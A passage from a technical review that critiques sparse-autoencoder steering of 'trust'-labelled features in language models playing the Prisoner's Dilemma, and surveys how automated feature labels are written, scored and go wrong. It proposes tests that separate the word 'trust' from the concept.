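| Environment | Llama 3 8B | 42% | 95% | −53 |
| Blue | Llama 3 8B | 81% | 27% | +54 |
| Good/bad faith | Llama 3 8B | 47% | 75% | −28 |

The colour features were a check on the method, since a feature for the word "blue" should make the model write "blue", and they had the largest effects. "Sacrifice" had the largest effect of the social-concept features, but it is polysemantic, firing on descriptions of sacrifice, hope and victims, and on sentences that oppose violence. For many histories, the probability of defection rose and fell as the steering strength of "Sacrifice" increased.

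The trust feature, number 7445, fires largely on mentions of trust. It did not fire on the prompt, so the screen could not have selected it, and Chojnacki must have found it separately, perhaps by its label. Chojnacki did not consider the other 14,000 or so features that did not fire on the prompt.

### Why the trust feature had so little effect

The simplest explanation is that feature 7445 tracks the word "trust". The feature did not respond to the prompt, even though the prompt puts the model in a situation where it could be cheated, which is close to what Mayer and colleagues mean by a need for trust. A feature for the word would behave this way. Adding the feature might make a model more likely to write about trust, but the experiment measured only the choice between two colours, so it could not have detected that effect. A useful test would be to insert a sentence such as "you trust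 your partner" into the prompt. If the feature fired on the sentence and the model's choice stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the feature tracks a topic that doesn't affect how the model plays.

Another possibility is that Gemma-2B uses no representation of trust in this game and simply continues a pattern of colours. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found something similar in Llama 3 8B. They gave the model histories in which the players kept repeating an action, and measured its preference between the two actions after each layer. When the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", the preference for cooperating jumped to 95 percent near the end of the network, then fell to 39 percent at the last layer. With the neutral labels "Circle" and "Square", the jump disappeared, and the model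 mostly favoured whichever action the history repeated, with a probability of 85 to 93 percent. Green and blue are also neutral labels, and continuing a pattern would fit with the large effects of the colour features, but this is only indirect evidence because Gemma-2B is a different, smaller model.

The method could also have missed a real effect. Trust should matter more after some histories than others, and δ averages over all of them. The partner has always chosen green in 8 of the 64 histories. If defection were 24 points lower with the feature added than with it subtracted in those eight, and the same either way in the rest, the average difference would be 3 points, which is what Chojnacki found. δ also leaves out any effect that adding and subtracting the feature have in common. A feature that lowered defection to 20 percent both when added and when subtracted would have a δ of zero.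 Both averages for the trust feature are a little below the unsteered 55 percent, although a shift that small could be a side effect of disturbing the model.

Neuronpedia lists other candidates besides feature 7445. One, in layer 10 of Gemma-2B, is labeled "concepts related to trust and its underlying factors". It fires on about one token in 140, so it must respond to much more than the word "trust". Its label may be unreliable, because the tokens it promotes most are a jumble that includes "paradiso" and "AssertionError". Another feature, in layer 6, has a label that refers to the word "trust" itself, and Neuronpedia lists "TRUST" and "Trust" among the tokens it promotes. Neuronpedia also has a feature for "phrases indicating levels of trust and subjective judgment" in the Llama 3 dictionary that Chojnacki used, but it does not appear among his results.

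A deeper problem with using this game to look for trust is that expecting cooperation is not a reason to cooperate, unless the partner would retaliate in later rounds. A player who is sure that the partner will choose green earns $7 by choosing blue and only $5 by choosing green. Das and Dube (2026) show a model acting on this logic in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*. In their experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing played 30-round games against five fixed strategies. After each sentence of its reasoning, they measured which strategy it attributed to its opponent and which move it favoured. In one round against an opponent that always cooperated, the model took about 34 sentences to identify that strategy, and its probability of defecting rose sharply within about five more. Against an opponent that copied the model's previous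 move, recognising the strategy led the model to cooperate.

A feature for "my partner will cooperate" could therefore raise or lower defection, depending on what the model predicts will happen next, and the two effects could cancel out over 64 histories. Mayer defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which fits the green choice better because a player who chooses green can end up with nothing. But a model could also choose green out of generosity or habit.

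The explanation that the feature represents the word "trust" has the most direct support, based on the text it activates on and the fact that it does not activate on the prompt. The other explanations could also be true, since a feature for the word could have no effect on a model that was only continuing a pattern. The result is good evidence that this feature does not control cooperation in this game, but weak evidence about whether Gemma-2B represents trust at all.

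### The sign of the good/bad faith feature

Chojnacki considered feature 30695 in Llama 3, which he called "good faith/bad faith", the most promising. He valued it because it was monosemantic, its meaning was relevant to human values, and defection changed almost steadily with its steering strength for every history. He hypothesised that steering with it might make agents more cooperative outside the game, but he did not test this.

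However, the paper contradicts itself about which way the feature works. In the main text, adding it gives 47 percent defection and subtracting it gives 75 percent, which matches the abstract's claim that it lowers defection by 28 points. The appendix reverses these numbers in both its table and its text. The table also reverses the numbers for the trust feature, giving 50 percent when it is added and 47 percent when it is subtracted. The main text and appendix agree about "sacrifice", so the reversals don't come from a general difference in how they define positive and negative steering.

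The discrepancy matters little for trust, because a difference of 3 points is small in either direction, but it determines what feature 30695 should be called. If adding the feature lowers defection, "good faith" describes its effect. If adding it raises defection, "bad faith" would be a better name, or the effect may have nothing to do with faith. The name "good/bad faith" fits both results, so neither could count against it. The direction of the effect matters more in practice than for naming. If the appendix's figures are right, someone who added the feature to make an agent more cooperative would instead raise its defection rate from about 70 to 75 percent. Chojnacki published his code, so rerunning this one experiment should resolve the discrepancy.

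The tokens that the feature promotes suggest that it may help the model finish a set phrase once it has written "good". According to Neuronpedia, these tokens are "taste", "standing", "faith", "conscience" and "stead", all of which can follow "in good". The feature also suppresses tokens including "good" and "goodness", which would fit this interpretation because the model has already written "good". This does not explain why the feature affects the choice between green and blue, but a feature that completes set phrases would be a poor basis for predicting how an agent will negotiate. Neuronpedia's label mentions only good and bad faith in negotiations and agreements.

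### Choosing features from the tails

Chojnacki plotted δ for every feature he tested and looked for interesting ones in the tails of the distribution, where the effects were largest. This is a sensible way to find features that control a choice, but it makes their names less trustworthy. Any set of 2,339 directions will have some with large effects, and a reader who knows that the "sacrifice" feature increases cooperation can easily think of a reason why. It is harder to explain "environment", which had an even larger effect in two models. The results would have looked like a clear success for interpretable steering if "trust" had had a large effect and "environment" a small one.

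A fairer test would fix the names and predicted signs before steering, then check them on new histories and a reworded game. It would also compare the results with those from random directions of the same length, to show how large a δ arises without any relevant meaning. Chojnacki did not report a version with the colours swapped, so that blue was cooperation and green defection, which would show whether "sacrifice" favours cooperating or just the word "green".

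Chojnacki judged whether a feature was monosemantic, meaning that it has a single meaning, by looking at its top-activating contexts and at a histogram of its activations over a body of text. For some features, the counts fall steadily as the activations get stronger. Others have a second, smaller peak at high activations, which suggests that the feature picks out a distinct group of inputs. Chojnacki treats this second peak as a sign that a feature is monosemantic. The trust feature has a second peak, but the sacrifice feature doesn't.

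This test suits features for words better than features for social concepts. The word "trust" is either there or not, so the histogram of a feature for it could well have two peaks, and it would look much the same if half of the strong activations came from "trust fund". Reliance on other people comes in degrees, so a feature that measured it might fire weakly when someone lends a pen and strongly when someone agrees to surgery. Since small acts of reliance are more common than large ones, the histogram could slope downwards even if the feature had only one meaning. The histogram can help to tell a clean feature from a messy one, but a researcher who used it to choose between candidate trust features might discard the better one.

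### Later models and later experiments

The models that Chojnacki steered in the game all date from 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters. How such models play depends heavily on the wording of the game, so a feature that changes behaviour under one wording may not do so under another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes experiments in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as a typical person, but Chojnacki's Llama 3 defected most of the time. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiments, Llama 3 8B cooperated in 2 percent of rounds when the prompt named the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the prompt presented the same payoffs as a neutral task, it cooperated in about half of the rounds, and in all of them if it always gave its most likely answer. Three larger models cooperated in 89 to 100 percent of rounds when the actions were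 called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but in only 36 to 52 percent when they were called "Circle" and "Square".

More recent models mostly defect when they play only once. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o on the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other social dilemmas. They told each model to maximise its own points. The five newer ones almost always defected, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers also had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons the models gave for their choices. In the one-shot games, the models almost never mentioned trust or the common good.

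Cooperation increased when the researchers changed the rules. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from everyone defecting and 1 is the payoff from everyone cooperating, the average payoff rose from 0.07 to 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, and to 0.80 when they could sign contracts that attached payments to particular actions. Trust was common among the models' written reasons in repeated games, and in games where players changed partners but could see a new partner's record. It was rare in games with contracts, even though those produced the most cooperation. This fits Mayer's distinction between trust and cooperation, since an enforceable contract reduces the need to rely on the other party. A search for a trust feature would therefore do better to compare repeated games with contract games than to look for whatever raises cooperation. However, a model's written reasons may not be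 the ones that determine its choice, and only one of these models, Qwen3-30B, has public weights that outside researchers could search.

The closest later work with SAEs is about altruism instead of trust. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, used the Dictator Game, in which a player divides 100 units of money with a stranger who has no say. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of prompts that differed in a single word, which made the player generous or selfish. The model gave away 49 percent of the money when generous and 22 percent when selfish. They then selected the 2,048 features from all 32 layers whose activity differed most between the generous and selfish prompts.

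They then kept the generous prompt but set some of these features to their values under the selfish one. Doing this with 328 features that are relatively active on multi-step reasoning tasks lowered giving by 10.3 points. Changing the same number of features, drawn at random from a less relevant part of the shortlist, lowered giving by 0.6 points. This is a stronger design than Chojnacki's because it selects features by a contrast in behaviour, changes many of them together and has a comparison group.

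Zhang and colleagues also combined 655 of the features into one steering direction and applied it to other games, with a prompt that did not assign a personality. One was the trust game, where economists measure trust by the share of its money that a player sends to the other player. The model's share rose from 16.4 percent to 43.2 percent when they added the direction, and fell to 2.8 percent when they subtracted it.

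But the direction comes from the Dictator Game, which involves no trust because the recipient makes no decision that the giver could rely on. The extra money could reflect generosity or a preference for equal shares, and another of their results favours equal shares. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Adding the direction raised both the model's offers and the smallest offer it would accept. A more generous or trusting player would have no obvious reason to demand more. Many of the features that promote words about strategy also promote terms such as "split" and "equal", or "zero" and "minimal". To isolate trust, researchers could compare the trust game with a version in which the other player cannot send anything back, and look for features that change how much the model sends only when the other player can.

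## How features are named and how the names go wrong

Training an SAE produces only numbers, so labels such as "trust" and "sacrifice" come from a separate step. Another language model usually writes them, and most go online without anyone reading them first.

### From activations to a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe individual neurons of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and then score the descriptions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for SAE features. It works in five steps:

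1. Run the model and its SAE over about 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature fires.
2. For each feature, choose 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it fires.
3. Show these to a language model called the explainer, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a short description.
4. Give the description to a second model, the scorer, which has to predict where the feature fires in other passages.
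5. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

Paulo and colleagues estimated that labeling a million features would cost about $200, but that checking the labels with one of the cheaper tests, on 100 passages per feature, would cost nearly $6,000. This gives anyone publishing a large dictionary a reason to skip the check.

### Scoring a label

In simulation scoring, the test that Bills and colleagues introduced, the scorer predicts an activation for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the predictions p:

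r = Σ(a_t − ā)(p_t − p̄) / √[Σ(a_t − ā)² × Σ(p_t − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and a score near 0 means the label doesn't help predict the activations.

In a made-up example, a feature fires on the word "trust" in two short passages, and also on "fund" in the second. One explainer labels it "the word 'trust'" and another labels it "trust between people".

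| Token | He | trusts | his | doctor | The | family | trust | fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Predicted from "the word 'trust'" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Predicted from "trust between people" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the first label, both averages are 2.5, the numerator is 110 and the two sums of squares are 94 and 150. The score is 110 / √(94 × 150), or 0.93. The second label scores only 0.61 because it misses the trust fund. But on the first passage alone, both labels would score 1, so a test without legal or financial text would not show which label is better.

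Simulation takes a lot of compute, and it tends to favour broad labels. EleutherAI, the research group behind the open-source pipeline, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only in certain contexts. A scorer given a broad label could mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation.

Paulo and colleagues therefore added tests that take less compute and also use passages where the feature doesn't fire. In detection, the scorer reads a whole passage and uses the label to predict whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the scorer judges whether they fit the label. A label can score well on one test and badly on the other. If a feature fires on "trust" only in legal documents, the label "the word 'trust'" will do well on fuzzing because the marked tokens fit it. It will do worse on detection if the passages where the feature doesn't fire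 use "trust" in other contexts, such as people trusting each other.

### Why the strongest activations give misleading names

An explainer given only a feature's top-activating contexts usually gets examples that are similar to each other. Suppose a feature fires most strongly when friends confide in each other, less strongly when patients rely on surgeons, and weakly on family trusts. The top contexts will all be about friends, so the explainer will probably label the feature "trust between friends". It isn't given the weaker examples, which show that the feature also responds to other kinds of trust between people and to a legal arrangement called a trust.

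Testing a label on the same kind of strongly activating passages it was written from hides the mistake. Detection results are often summarised as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active passages that the scorer recognises and the share of silent passages that it rejects. If the scorer recognises 9 of 10 top passages about friends and rejects all 10 silent ones, the balanced accuracy is 95 percent. If the 10 active passages instead come from the feature's whole range of activation strengths, and the scorer recognises only 5 of them but still rejects all the silent ones, balanced accuracy falls to 75 percent.

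Paulo and colleagues found this pattern when they compared ways of choosing examples for more than 500 features. Labels based on top passages were better at ruling out passages where the feature was inactive, but they missed more of the active ones, especially where the feature fired weakly. Choosing examples evenly from the whole activation range sometimes produced labels too broad to be useful. The prompt also calls for a concise description of what the examples have in common and allows the explainer to ignore uninformative ones. This encourages neat labels even for mixed features, where the examples that don't fit are the informative ones.

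*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a reasonable compromise by showing the explainer up to ten top-activating passages and five from each quarter of the activation range. Two models write labels, and each tests the other's labels. Some of the passages where the feature doesn't fire are deliberately difficult, because a feature with a similar direction fires on them. For a trust feature, these might be passages about loyalty or confidence.

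### How much the scores mean

A high score can also reflect how the test was built. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 GPT-2 features. Silent passages had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, and active passages had 1.9. A simple rule based on the number of marks in the silent passages, without the label, reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9 percent. Language models given the label reached 83.8 percent.

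Chen did not find that the language models were using the shortcut of counting marks, so their scores may still reflect the labels. In a simulation test on text without such clues, one scorer achieved an average correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features. The labels clearly contain information, but a fuzzing score of 84 percent is less impressive given that counting marks scores 97 percent.

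Scores for individual features are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text, the sample of passages, the explainer and the wording of the labels. Together, these changes affected scores more than the type of SAE did. The average over many features barely moved, but on most of the tests, the ten highest-scoring features under one random sample had no reliable overlap with the ten highest-scoring under another. This is a problem for someone choosing one trust feature from several candidates, because the choice depends on individual scores. Fuzzing was the least reliable test, although Paulo and colleagues had found that it agreed best with human ratings.

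### Five trust features on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia lists several features with labels about trust, along with the tokens each one promotes. These are the tokens whose next-token scores rise most when the feature's direction is added to the output.

| Feature | Labels | Some promoted tokens | Fires on about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 0, no. 22965 | "occurrences of the word 'trust'"; "mentions of the concept of 'trust'" | Trust, trustees, trustee, Foundation, Fund | 1 token in 8,300 |
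| GPT-2, layer 5, no. 5846 | "phrases related to trust or reliability"; "instances of the word 'trusted' in various contexts" | trustworthy, trusted, intermediary, informant | 1 in 2,800 |
| GPT-2, layer 5, no. 176 | "references to trust or trustworthiness"; "phrases concerning trust and reliability in information" | worthiness, worthy, fulness, rapport | 1 in 4,500 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 17, no. 56188 | "the concept of trust and related terms" | worthy, ee, fully, ful | 1 in 8,300 |
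| Gemma-2-9B-it, layer 31, no. 15654 | "phrases that express concepts of trust and community engagement"; "'trust' and its inflections"; "trust" | trust, trusting, trusted, 信任 (Chinese for "trust") | 1 in 310 |

Of Neuronpedia's two labels for the layer 0 feature, one describes a word and the other a concept. The word label is much more likely to be right, because SAEs in this series read the residual stream before the layer runs, and before layer 0 the stream contains only the token and its position. The feature therefore cannot distinguish "I trust you" from "trust fund". The promoted tokens "trustees", "Foundation" and "Fund" are consistent with the word label, since they belong to the legal and charitable senses of "trust". But they are weak evidence about how the feature affects GPT-2's output, because twelve layers of processing come after it.

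The two layer 5 features are hard to tell apart by their labels, particularly the older ones, "trust or reliability" and "trust or trustworthiness", but they promote quite different tokens. According to Neuronpedia, feature 5846 promotes words that could follow "trusted", such as "intermediary" and "informant", which supports the label about that word. Many of the tokens it lists for feature 176 are endings that turn "trust" into "trustworthiness" or "trustworthy". The Llama feature has the most abstract label of the five, but its top tokens on Neuronpedia are also nearly all word endings. It may do little more than help the model finish a word that begins with "trust".

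The Gemma feature, from the chat version of a 9-billion-parameter Google model, is the most likely to represent more than English spelling, because it also promotes the Chinese word for "trust". GPT-4o mini wrote its Neuronpedia label about community engagement, and two versions of Gemini wrote the two shorter labels. Judging by its name, the method used for the Gemini labels also uses the promoted tokens. Almost all of these are forms of "trust", which could explain why the labels were reduced to that word.

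None of the three labels seems to fit the whole feature. It fires about 27 times as often as the GPT-2 feature for the word "trust". The two rates were measured on different text, but that could hardly explain such a large gap, so most of the feature's activations are probably on other words. "Community engagement" might describe some of them, or it might just be a theme shared by the passages given to GPT-4o mini. A sample of the weaker activations would help settle this.

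Different features often get the same label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found only 235 distinct labels among 722 hand-labelled features, and 82 percent of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. The sample mixes two models and many layers, and many of its features concern grammar, so the rate for social concepts in a single dictionary could be quite different.

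Detection tests each feature separately, so it does not penalise a shared label. McCann proposes a test that compares a feature with its closest neighbours, using passages where one fires and the other doesn't. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 50 percent. The label "trust or reliability" might score no higher for features 5846 and 176.

### Sorting the failures

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, sort naming failures by their cause. DECODE is a visual tool that shows researchers a feature's activating passages alongside labels from three explainers and the scores of those labels. The researchers then put each feature into one of five categories:

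- Well-explained: the labels describe what the passages have in common.
- Missed syntax: the explainers overlooked a pattern in form, such as a shared word ending.
- Missed context: they overlooked a shared topic or tone.
- Noisy activation: the passages have no coherent pattern, so no label could fit.
- Incoherent splitting: two features divide one concept arbitrarily. In one pair, the first feature fired on words starting with "sta" and the second only on "state".

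Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours sorting 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. These features came from a different dictionary than the trust feature above. Each researcher gave about 90 to 100 features a final category by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. By this count, 45 to 51 percent of the features were well explained and 43 to 46 percent were noisy.

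These percentages are rough. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a more careful sorting of 233 features, measuring agreement with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. The researchers' own judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. All three researchers did find that noise was the most common failure. Some of that "noise" may be polysemantic features, which have several distinct meanings and which Kim and colleagues acknowledge might need their own category.

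When Kim and colleagues replaced the researchers' judgment with fixed thresholds on automatic scores, 58 percent of the noisy features passed as well explained. A feature that fires on unrelated passages can therefore get a plausible label for a social concept, such as "trust and cooperation", and a passing score.

Labels can also influence the people who check them. Before reading the passages, one of the three researchers read the phrases that the explainers agreed on, and later changed three judgments to "well-explained". The two who read the passages first did not show this bias. Anyone checking a trust feature should therefore look at what it fires on before reading its label.

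DECODE's categories classify failures by where they came from, but someone choosing a feature also needs to know whether its name is too broad, too narrow or false. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that was labeled as being about web development but is actually about the programming language Dart. A passage about ordinary web pages, written to fit the label, did not activate the feature.

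Their example of a plausible but false label is "third-person verbs ending in '-s'", which GPT-5 gave to one feature. The new label refers to film titles containing the word "Hates", and a sentence with three such titles activated the feature strongly. But "hates" is itself a third-person verb ending in "-s", so the old label might be too broad rather than false. The new one might be too narrow, since the example includes no sentence in which someone hates something outside a film title. Telling these errors apart requires testing whether passages that fit the label activate the feature, and whether the label fits other passages that activate it.

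### Labels based on what a feature does

All of these labels describe the text that makes a feature fire, but people often want to use the feature for steering, which depends on its effect on the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried two ways of describing that effect. The first multiplies the feature's direction d_i by W_U, the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token:

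w = W_U LayerNorm(d_i)

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before this step. The highest values in w show which tokens the feature promotes, and the lowest values show which it suppresses. An explainer turns these two lists into a label. The second method sets the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 random passages, and records which tokens' scores change most. This method captures effects that pass through later layers.

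One feature fires on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. A name based on only one of these facts would be misleading. Together, they suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

To test whether a label described a feature's effect, the researchers steered the model with that feature and, separately, with two random ones, then asked another model which of the three sets of texts matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For residual stream features in Gemma 2 2B, labels based on activating passages were right 49 percent of the time, and labels based on the feature's effect on output were right about 55 to 57 percent of the time. The output-based labels were worse at describing which inputs activate a feature. Labels based on both kinds of evidence did best on both tests, by 6 to 10 percentage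 points.

In a manual comparison of input-based and output-based labels for 100 features, the two labels were similar for 41 percent of the features and had no clear relation for 13 percent. For the rest, the output-based label was either more general or described a different aspect of the feature. The comparison included only labels that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among labels in general.

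Some features for social concepts may be easier to recognise from their effects on the model's output than from the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. A search based on activating passages would probably miss it. The tokens a feature promotes can also cast doubt on its name, as they did with the "good/bad faith" feature from the Prisoner's Dilemma study.

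Output-based labels also depend on the model's vocabulary. A feature that makes an assistant more willing to act on claims it can't check might promote "sure" or "here" as the first word of an answer, but no words related to trust. These methods would label it a feature for agreeable openings.

### Testing and training the explainer

An explainer model can test possible labels instead of accepting the first one. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 read the ten passages that most strongly activated a feature and proposed four explanations. For each explanation, it wrote a text that should activate the feature, saw how strongly the feature responded, and then accepted, rejected or revised the explanation or tried another text. The final label could include every explanation that survived testing, so it could cover the different meanings of a polysemantic feature.

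These experiments confirmed that a feature labelled as being about thread synchronisation in programming fires on locks in several programming languages, but not on "He turned the lock on the door." The same approach would suit trust, where the test texts could include a trust fund, a friend keeping a secret, and a story about reliance that never uses the word "trust".

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on 120 features from three models, using GPT-5 for both. Their main measure, generative accuracy, is the share of sentences written from a label that activate the feature to at least half of its previous maximum. SAGE scored higher in all twelve combinations of model and layer, by between 29 and 458 percent, and averaged 0.59 against 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method. The average simulation scores were much closer, at 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia's method. Each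 combination had only ten features, which makes the largest percentages unreliable.

The difference between the two measures probably arises because SAGE's experiments check whether text that fits an explanation activates the feature, which is also what generative accuracy measures. This check removes labels that are too broad, but labels that are too narrow can pass easily. If a feature fires on all kinds of reliance but is labelled "one friend trusting another", every sentence written from the label could activate it, giving a perfect score.

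SAEExplainer uses similar feedback to train the explainer. He et al. inserted a feature's direction into the explainer's own activations, so that it could write a label without seeing any passages. They first trained it to imitate Neuronpedia's labels, then had it write six candidate labels per feature. Another model wrote four texts for each candidate, and the candidate's score was the feature's highest activation on any of them. They then trained the explainer to prefer the best candidate to a plausible one that scored lower, and repeated this once with new candidates.

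On layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, generative accuracy was 34 percent with Neuronpedia's default labels and 58 percent with the new labels. The share of labels that passed Gur-Arieh's input test rose from 49 to 68 percent, and the share that passed the output test rose from 69 to 76 percent. The new labels also scored higher than GPT-5's labels, but by only about 4 to 6 percentage points on each measure.

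SAEExplainer's labels were also better at distinguishing different features. He and colleagues took the tenth of feature pairs with the least similar directions and measured what share were also in the tenth with the most similar labels. If labels were unrelated to directions, this would be 10 percent. It was 16 percent for Neuronpedia's default labels and 4 percent for SAEExplainer's.

He and colleagues noticed a drawback to rewarding high activations. When the explainer had more candidates to choose from, its labels became better at activating features but worse at describing their effect on the output. They suggest that searching for strong activations narrows the meaning of the labels. For a trust feature, the text with the highest activation may well repeat the word "trust", even if the feature also responds weakly to people relying on each other. The training would then favour the label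 about the word.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also trains a model to name features directly from their directions, and found that the model could label features from dictionaries it had not seen. This method avoids collecting passages to write the labels, but someone still has to test the labels on passages to see whether they are right.

### Why social concepts are easy to mislabel

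Trust, reliability, confidence and loyalty often appear in the same passages, so an explainer can label a feature with any of them and get a good score. The label is usually tested against random passages where the feature is inactive. Nearly all of these are about unrelated subjects, so the test catches only labels that are badly wrong. Even careful readers could disagree about whether a passage shows trust or only confidence.

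Social concepts share vocabulary with their opposites. A story about betrayal is likely to mention trust, promises and friendship. If a feature fires on broken trust, an explainer might reasonably call it "trust in relationships". The label would score well on a detection test that compares activating passages with random ones, because random passages rarely involve either trust or betrayal. But someone who added the feature to make an agent more trusting could make it less so. Contrastive prompts in which the same people keep or break the same promise would expose the mistake.

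Explainers may also be biased toward themes that sound human over dull patterns in form. One of the researchers who used DECODE said that surface patterns were easier to overlook than meanings, and the explainers sometimes missed them too. "The concept of trust and related terms" is a more natural description of a set of passages than "the first part of a longer word", even when the second is closer to what the feature does. A feature for Dart or plural nouns has no such appealing alternative description.

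## Whether a feature covers a concept or only its vocabulary

To measure a feature's sensitivity to trust, researchers need examples chosen without using the feature, and these are hard to collect. If one passage in a hundred depicts trust, they must read about 10,000 random passages to find 100 examples, whereas checking specificity might mean reading only 100 passages on which the feature fires. Searching for the word "trust" would be quicker, but a feature that detects only the word would do well on the resulting passages.

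The feature in the earlier example, with a specificity of 90 percent and a sensitivity of 45 percent, could be detecting only the word "trust". It would have those figures if the word appeared in 45 of the 100 passages that depict trust and in 5 of the 900 that don't.

### A four-way test

One solution is to vary the word and the concept separately. This gives four kinds of text, which should otherwise be as similar as possible:

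| | Depicts trust | Does not depict trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Contains "trust"** | Katherine trusted her neighbour with the house keys for the summer. | Katherine's family trust owned the house, and she kept the keys all summer. |
| **Does not contain "trust"** | Katherine left the house keys with her neighbour for the summer. | Katherine locked the house and kept the keys all summer. |

Researchers could write 100 such sets about friends, patients, bank customers and so on, and measure the percentage of each kind of text on which a feature fires. The table shows hypothetical results for three invented features.

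| Invented feature | Word and trust | Word only | Trust only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the word | 96 | 94 | 3 | 1 |
| Detects trust | 95 | 6 | 91 | 2 |
| Detects the word when it refers to people | 95 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

Many searches compare texts about trust with unrelated texts, which roughly means comparing the first column with the last. The difference is 93 to 95 points for all three features, so telling them apart requires the two middle columns.

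Two averages summarise the four rates:

word effect = ½ [(r_both − r_trust only) + (r_word only − r_neither)]

trust effect = ½ [(r_both − r_word only) + (r_trust only − r_neither)]

The word detector has a word effect of 93 points and a trust effect of 2, while the trust detector has a word effect of 4 and a trust effect of 89. The third feature misses 96 percent of the texts that depict trust without the word, but its effects are 49 and 45, so someone who looked only at the effects could mistake it for a partial trust detector. The trust-only rate, which is measured on those texts, is therefore the first one to check. With 100 texts of each kind, each rate is uncertain by up to about 10 points.

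The word-only group should include denials, such as "Katherine did not trust her neighbour", because a feature that fires on these but not on "family trust" may track trust as a topic. The trust-only group should leave out close synonyms such as "rely" and "confide". All four groups should mention the keys, or a feature for keys could be mistaken for a trust feature. A feature that passes this test has only been shown to track depictions of trust, and might not fire when the model itself relies on a user.

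### Removing the emotion words

Research on emotion has the same problem, because most of its test texts name the emotions they convey. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, examined what information about emotion remains in a model's activations when the text omits those words. The study used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a label from activations, rather than SAEs.

Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that convey eight emotions through events and behaviour alone. In one, a table is set for two, but one plate is untouched and an urn stands across from it. Each emotion appears in three kinds of situation. Grief, for example, can follow a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. For comparison, Keeman used 96 neutral scenes on the same subjects and 80 texts that name emotions, taken from an existing collection.

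In six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes separated the emotional scenes from the neutral ones almost perfectly. Their AUROC, which is the chance that a probe scores a random emotional scene above a random neutral one, was at least 0.999. To check that the probes weren't just detecting vivid writing, Keeman tested 24 neutral stories with as much sensory detail as the emotional scenes. On average, the probe gave these stories a 4 percent probability of being emotional, and it classified none of them that way.

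The eight emotions were a little harder to tell apart in texts that didn't name them. The AUROC was between 0.933 and 0.989 for these texts, compared with 0.999 or 1.000 for texts that named the emotion, and it dropped most for the smallest models. The missing words may not explain the whole drop, since the two sets of texts also differ in author and style.

These results show that a model's activations can carry information about emotion when the text contains no emotion words. They don't show that this information is independent of vocabulary, because a word like "urn" can also indicate grief. Keeman tested whether scenes of the same emotion resemble each other across different situations, and none of the 48 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But with so few scenes, the test would probably have missed a real effect. No independent readers checked which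 emotions the scenes convey.

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Keeman tried to address this by copying activations from one text into another and seeing how the model's answer changed. But Keeman describes success in one place as a shift towards the emotion of the source text and in another as correctly naming the emotion of the receiving text, so the result is hard to interpret.

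Keeman used a scheme of eight emotions that includes trust, but represented trust by its most intense form, admiration. A person can admire a surgeon without depending on one, so these scenes test something closer to perceived trustworthiness than to trust as Mayer and colleagues define it.

### SAE features without the words

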